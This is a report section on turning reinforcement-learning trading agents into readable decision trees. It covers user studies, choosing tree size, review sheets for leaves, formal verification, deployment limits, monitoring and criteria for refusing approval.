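A tree can also help explain single actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined a small tree with a diagram of causes to explain why an agent acted and what the action would make possible next. On most of the six test problems, the small trees predicted the agent's actions about as well as trees of unlimited size. Ninety people then answered questions about new situations in three scenarios based on the strategy game StarCraft II. They were right 60% to 81% of the time with explanations and 38% to 62% without them.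 The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from the tree and how much from the causal information.

Other studies mainly measured people's preferences. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced five states of the pole-balancing task through a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them, but the paper does not report how many answers were right. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, interviewed eight specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery. Trees were their favourite of three explanation formats, but the study did not test whether trees helped them understand a model, and the recommendations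 came from clinical experts instead of a trained system.

Portelli's study is the only one of these about trading. Twelve novices with some connection to finance rated seven explanations, including the tree for the TD3 agent. Nine said they could follow the agent's decision process from the tree, and three were neutral. Opinions on the thresholds were mixed, understandably, since the tree uses rescaled indicators. One test, for example, checks whether "turbulence" is above −0.318, a number with no obvious meaning in the market. The thesis gives two conflicting counts of how many people preferred the picture of the tree to a written description, so it does not show which format works better.

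Nobody in Portelli's study had to predict what the agent would do. The tree matched the agent's label on only 57% of days, so someone who read the tree perfectly would still have been wrong about the agent on the other 43%. If people read it correctly 85% of the time, as in the maze experiment, they would predict the agent correctly on only about half of days, while always guessing "sell" would have been right on 45%. The participants' confidence that they could follow the agent therefore mostly reflected how well they thought they understood the tree.

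### Linear rules and formulas in the leaves

A linear rule can be shorter than a tree. Kohler and colleagues print one for a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It calculates a score for each of three actions from the car's position p and speed v, and picks the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do not push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

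At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At v = −0.01 they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. The strategy is roughly to push in the direction the car is already moving. This is hard to see from the nine numbers but would be obvious from a tree with one test on v. Kohler and colleagues also cite earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations.

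A linear rule works well when each input always pushes the decision in the same direction, as in the rule that EXPLAIN found for bid and ask sizes. It fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose an agent sends market orders when the spread is narrow in a calm market or wide in a stressed one, and otherwise waits. A linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations of spread and stress right. A tree needs four leaves to get them all right.

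A compromise is a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, which suits agents that choose quantities. If an agent sells between 0 and 10,000 shares a minute, depending on how many are left, a tree with fixed quantities needs ten leaves to stay within 500 shares of the right amount. One formula, "shares left divided by minutes left", may be enough for calm markets, with another for stressed ones. But the formulas quickly become long. With five inputs, a tree with four leaves has three thresholds and 24 numbers in its formulas. For a choice between passive and aggressive orders, leaves without formulas are usually easier to check.

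### Choosing a size

The number of leaves is only a proxy for how easy a tree is to understand, as Ringer and Tokic acknowledge. A tree with eight leaves that tests the spread, the time left and the shares left may be clearer than one with four leaves that tests rescaled indicators. A firm should therefore start with inputs that have an economic meaning and show the thresholds in ticks, shares or minutes. It can also combine related inputs into a single measure, such as shares left per remaining minute. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the source of Ringer and Tokic's copying method, also allows tests that combine several meaningful inputs.

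The firm should set the maximum size before fitting the tree. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep adding leaves until the results look good, and the fitting program will use them. The maze and highway experiments, which scored people's answers, used trees with four to ten leaves. They provide some evidence for a limit of about ten, although none from professional traders, and they do not show that people can understand a tree with 32 leaves.

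Within that limit, the firm should plot the number of leaves against both the return gap and the rise in CVaR. The example with 10,000 orders shows why the firm needs both measures. A one-leaf tree always waits. A two-leaf tree uses the volatility split from the previous section. It catches 190 of the 200 stressed orders but also sends market orders in 60 calm cases. Adding a third leaf corrects those 60 cases.

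| Leaves | Agreement with the teacher | Return gap, basis points | Rise in CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.060 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.003 | 0.7 |

The second leaf removes almost all the extra risk. The third improves agreement but leaves CVaR unchanged, because CVaR depends on the ten stressed orders that the tree still gets wrong.

Real curves will be less smooth, as the landing results show, so the firm should fit several trees of each size and plot the range of results. If no tree within the size limit keeps both the return gap and the rise in CVaR acceptably small, the firm can still trade with a larger tree, but its reviewers should not approve it on the grounds that they understand it.

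## Reviewing, deploying and monitoring the tree

A firm that has copied a network into a tree has to decide whether the tree will replace the network or only describe it. If the network keeps trading, the firm has to keep checking that the tree describes it accurately. The firm doesn't face this choice with an agent like Vyetrenko and Xu's, because its tree and its table are the same policy.

### Replacing the network or describing it

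In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using the readable model itself. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even when it gives the same answer as the model, it may rely on different inputs. When something goes wrong, the user has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

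Rudin adds that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an equally good readable one exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how well readable ones perform. A trading firm could easily adopt that as an internal rule.

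The best reply to Rudin is that the network may earn more in trading. Most of Rudin's examples are single predictions, whereas an execution agent makes a series of decisions, and a mistake in one can affect the next. In Ringer and Tokic's running task, the tree earned 44% less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that small trees matched networks on most of eight video games but not on Tennis, and failed to control two simulated robots. A network might also handle stressed markets better, for example by combining more weak signs of a coming fall than a small tree has room for. Rudin accepts that some fields may need an opaque model, although she had not yet encountered such a field.

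The return gap and the rise in CVaR measure how much the readable policy costs. The three-leaf tree at the end of the previous section costs 0.003 basis points more per order than its teacher, or $3,000 on 10,000 orders of $1 million each. The average cost of the worst 1% of orders rises by 0.7 basis points, or $70 an order. Few firms would keep an unreadable network to save so little. If the return gap were one basis point, the network would save $1 million on the same orders, and the firm would have a good reason to keep it.

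If the firm keeps the network, the tree does not explain the orders on which the two disagree. With 99% agreement, that is 100 of the 10,000 orders, and they may be the ones that lose the most. The firm should therefore run the tree alongside the network and record each disagreement, the state of the market and the result. Letting the tree overrule the network whenever they disagree would produce the same actions as using the tree alone.

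### A review sheet for the leaves

Reviewers can go through the tree one leaf at a time, whichever model trades. The sheet below uses illustrative numbers for an invented tree that sells 100,000 shares in an hour, with costs in basis points. "Worst losses" means the average cost of the most expensive tenth of visits to the leaf.

| Leaf | Condition | Action | Share of visits | Mean cost | Worst losses | Economic reason |
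|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Price down by 10 ticks or less in five minutes; at most 2,500 shares left per remaining minute | Passive | 88% | 0.6 | 4 | There is time to wait, and waiting avoids paying the spread |
| B | Price down by 10 ticks or less; more than 2,500 shares left per remaining minute | Aggressive | 9% | 1.5 | 3 | The sale is behind schedule |
| C | Price down by more than 10 ticks; spread of one or two ticks | Aggressive | 2.2% | 4 | 8 | The price may fall further, and selling is still cheap |
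| D | Price down by more than 10 ticks; spread of three ticks or more | Passive | 0.8% | 6 | 55 | None, unless the spread soon narrows |

The reviewers should reject leaf D because of its cost in the worst cases, rather than its mean cost. Suppose market orders sent from the same states cost 7 basis points on average and 12 in the worst tenth of cases. Leaf D's waiting is then slightly cheaper on average but costs 43 basis points more in the worst tenth. Changing the leaf to market orders would raise the average cost of all orders by only 0.008 basis points, from 0.799 to 0.807.

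The firm should also find out where the bad rule came from. If the teacher sends market orders in these states, the tree is a poor copy, and the firm should refit it with more data on stressed markets. If the teacher waits too, the fault is in its training or the simulator, and correcting one leaf may leave similar errors in others.

The cost in each row should cover everything that happens until those shares are sold, whichever leaf sells them. Otherwise, when a limit order from leaf A never fills and the agent stops waiting, the loss is counted under B or C instead of A, which makes every passive leaf look too cheap.

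The sheet should also show how many visits each row is based on and how many separate market falls those visits came from. In a test with 10,000 orders, leaf D would have 80 visits, so its figure for the worst losses would be calculated from eight orders, possibly all from one afternoon.

A firm that buys an agent from a supplier should insist on named inputs and exact thresholds, because nobody could complete such a sheet without them.

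### What a firm can prove

A firm can check whether the tree follows some rules without any market data. For example, to check the rule "no market order when the spread is more than ten ticks", a reviewer reads the tests on the path to each leaf that sends market orders. If any path allows a spread of more than ten ticks, the tree breaks the rule.

After the firm corrects leaf D, leaves B, C and D all send market orders. Leaf C passes because it requires a spread of one or two ticks. Leaf B fails because its path doesn't test the spread, and leaf D fails because its path sets a minimum spread but no maximum. A spread of 15 ticks is a counterexample for both, even if no such spread occurred in the backtest.

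Adding one test at the top of the tree solves this. If the spread is more than ten ticks, the tree places a limit order and alerts a trader. The rule then holds in every possible state, as long as the tree receives the correct spread, but it isn't necessarily a good rule. In a crash with a spread of 15 ticks, the tree will wait, as the rejected version of leaf D did, so the trader has to respond quickly.

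Bastani and colleagues found and repaired a fault in a similar way. Their tree, which had 31 nodes, played perfectly in tests on a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and found a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others.

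This proof was possible because they knew exactly how the ball and paddle move. They had no such model for the original Atari game, so they checked only robustness, meaning how far the inputs have to change before the action can change. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The difference may be smaller today, because the comparison dates from 2018 and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists newer network checkers, such as α,β-CROWN.

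Robustness is useful in trading too, because a small error in the price feed could change the action. In the invented tree, if the sale is on schedule and the price is down by exactly ten ticks, a fall of one more tick changes the action from waiting to placing a market order.

Proving a claim about losses over time requires a model of how the market moves, and the proof applies only while the market behaves as the model assumes. Under a model in which the price falls by at most one cent a minute, 100,000 shares left unsold for an hour provably lose at most $60,000. If bad news cuts the price by two dollars at once, that assumption fails and the loss is $200,000.

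Where a reliable model exists, a proof can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six tree policies for balancing a pole on a cart, all with almost perfect average scores. All six passed a check of the first ten steps, the length Bastani and colleagues had used for this task, but none passed a check of 200 steps. For one tree, König and colleagues simulated 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to failure within 200 steps. A test with 1,000 random starts would have had about a 0.01% chance of including one of them.

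König and colleagues retrained pole-balancing trees from states that led to safety violations. The average number of steps the researchers could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. A firm that changes a tree to make it easier to prove safe should therefore measure the tree's trading results again.

### When the proof covers only the tree

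If the network trades, a proof about the tree does not automatically apply to the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how much the two can differ. They trained networks to steer five simulated drones towards three targets on a grid and copied the networks into trees, which chose the same action in 97.9% of test states. They then tested the trees against 18 requirements with a model checker, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a given model. The trees met 16 requirements, including all five on safety. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

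To apply such a result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound guarantees a collision risk below 1% only if the tree disagrees with the network on fewer than about one decision in 29,000.

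Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks in 10,000 runs. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of runs, and the three safety figures compared were all within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. This is good evidence about the networks, but a firm could run such simulations without a tree. Even the results for the trees are not complete proofs, because the model checker relied on estimates of how the other drones behave.

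It also helped that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough to threaten a collision. In the trading example with 10,000 orders, by contrast, the tree that always waits disagrees with its teacher only in stressed markets, where mistakes are most expensive.

Each of the drone trees has about 1,800 leaves, far too many for a review sheet. For an audit, Farooq and Iqbal suggest tracing only the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives a tree of 8 to 15 nodes. A firm with a large trading tree could do the same for the leaves with the worst losses.

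### Editing, retesting and keeping a log

People can often correct a readable policy without retraining it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from the video game Seaquest. The instructions tell the player to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for collecting them, so the trained agent rarely brought them to the surface. Adding a rule to go up once a diver is on board raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

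One of the six tests in a decision tree for playing Pong used the opponent's height on the screen, because that height almost always matched the ball's. The tree would have failed against an opponent that stood still after each shot. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's fixed this without making the tree play worse in the normal game. A trading tree might similarly test the spread when it should test volatility, and a trader who notices can change the input.

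Every edit needs a new test of the whole tree. If the corrected leaf D sells early in a crash, the agent will have fewer shares left, so it will visit the other leaves in different states and their costs may change. The firm should repeat the simulations, the review sheet and the proofs, using some stressed periods that nobody looked at when choosing the edit.

The log should record each change, the reason for it, the results before and after it, and the person who approved it. ESMA already expects much of this. According to the legal bulletin RegAlert, firms must timestamp, approve and record all material changes. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of trading controls among the weaknesses the UK regulator found. With a tree, each entry can be as specific as "leaf D: passive to aggressive".

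### Starting to trade

The next step is paper trading, in which the tree receives live market data and the firm records the orders the tree would have sent. This shows whether the inputs arrive correctly and on time, and whether they lead to each leaf about as often as in the tests. It cannot show whether limit orders would have filled or how far market orders would have moved the price.

Paper trading also gives little evidence about rare leaves. An agent that places 200 child orders a day will place 4,000 in a month of 20 trading days. On average, 32 of these would reach leaf D, but in a calm month there may be none. The firm should therefore also replay past crashes through the software it will use for live trading.

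The tree can then start with a small amount of capital. Live results build up faster for common leaves than for rare ones. If a leaf has 300 independent visits without an unacceptable loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of such losses is about 1%. Leaf A would reach 300 visits in two days, but leaf D would need about 188 trading days, and most of its visits might not be independent because they came from the same few falls in price. Increases in capital should depend on the evidence for the leaves that handle stress, not on the number of profitable weeks.

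Small trades also understate the market impact of full-size ones. Under the square-root pattern described earlier, the impact per share is ten times as high for the full amount as for a pilot at 1% of that size. If the firm moves from 1% to 5%, 25% and then 100%, the impact per share roughly doubles at each step, and the firm can compare each result with its forecast before increasing the size again.

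The cap should apply to the total amount the agent has to sell. If the firm instead capped each market order in leaf D, the agent would sell more slowly in a crash and be left with more shares.

The limits on orders, positions and losses should be in a separate program, so that an error in the tree cannot switch them off. That program should use the exchange's own reports to count the shares sold. If it used the same count as the tree, one wrong number could make both fail. The European Commission describes three layers of control in RTS 6: checks before each order, alerts during trading, and monitoring of market and credit risk afterwards.

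The firm should test the tree with these limits switched on. If they often block its orders, the strategy being traded is no longer the one the reviewers approved. The firm also has to decide in advance who will sell the remaining shares if a limit stops the agent.

### Monitoring and approving again

Once the tree is trading, the firm should compare each leaf's visits and losses with those on the review sheet. In 1,000 orders, leaf B should have about 90 visits. If visits were independent, the standard error would be about 9, so 130 visits would be a clear warning. In practice visits tend to cluster, so the firm should base the normal range on how much the count varied from day to day in the tests.

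The overall average can hide a serious problem in a rare leaf. If the cost of the corrected leaf D doubles from 7 to 14 basis points, the average for all orders rises by only 7%, from 0.81 to 0.86. The figures for each leaf also help to find the cause. More visits to leaves C and D mean sharp price falls have become more common. If leaf A has a normal number of visits but its cost has risen, limit orders may be filling less often than they did in the simulator.

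If the network trades, the firm also needs to monitor how often the tree disagrees with it, especially in stressed markets. A rising disagreement rate means the reviewers' description of the network is becoming less accurate, even if the network is still making money.

Retraining creates a new policy, which needs new approval. The European Commission's testing rules in RTS 6 also apply to any "substantial update". Vyetrenko and Xu point out that their agent can keep updating its Q-values from live trading. This may help it adapt, but any update could change an action in the table, and the approved tree would then no longer describe the agent. It is safer to keep the approved table fixed, update a copy, and replace the original only after a review.

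For a table with 48 states, reviewers can compare the old and new actions row by row. If three actions have changed, they can check those first and then test the complete policy. For a network, the firm should compare the old and new trees by their actions on the same states rather than by their splits.

### When to refuse approval

The firm should refuse to let the agent trade if any of these conditions applies:

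- A leaf has unacceptable losses or no convincing economic reason, and the firm cannot correct it without causing a problem elsewhere.
- The tree can break a fixed rule, such as the maximum spread for market orders.
- The tree is meant to trade, but its return gap or its rise in CVaR is above the limit that the firm set before the test.
- The network is meant to trade, but its disagreements with the tree are concentrated in stressed markets.
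- The evidence on stressed markets comes from only one or two crises, and the firm could not afford the loss if the agent failed in the next one.
- A simple strategy, such as selling equal amounts at regular intervals, has a similar average cost and a lower CVaR.
- Nobody is available to stop the agent and take over the remaining shares.

Some of these problems allow a partial approval. If leaves A and B are sound but there is too little evidence for C and D, the firm can let the tree trade until the price has fallen by ten ticks and then hand the order to a trader. This works only if the trader can take over within seconds, and the firm should rehearse the handover.

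### Could rivals copy or exploit the strategy?

A trading firm can show a tree to its reviewers and supervisors and keep it secret from everyone else. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret, and notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it.

Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defence against people who game a model. She argues that a model they can game was probably badly designed. A good credit score, for example, should improve only when the borrower becomes more creditworthy. This reasoning does not carry over well to trading. A rival who knows that the agent sends market orders once it has more than 2,500 shares left per minute can hold back and buy from it later at a lower price, which benefits the rival at the seller's expense without improving the strategy.

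Rivals usually see only the orders, however, and a network that sends the same orders as the tree reveals the same information. The tree is easier to leak, because someone leaving the firm could remember four leaves and their thresholds but not the weights of a neural network. Rudin's examples come from courts, credit and medicine, so they do not show how often this happens in trading. Limiting access to the exact thresholds is a sensible precaution.
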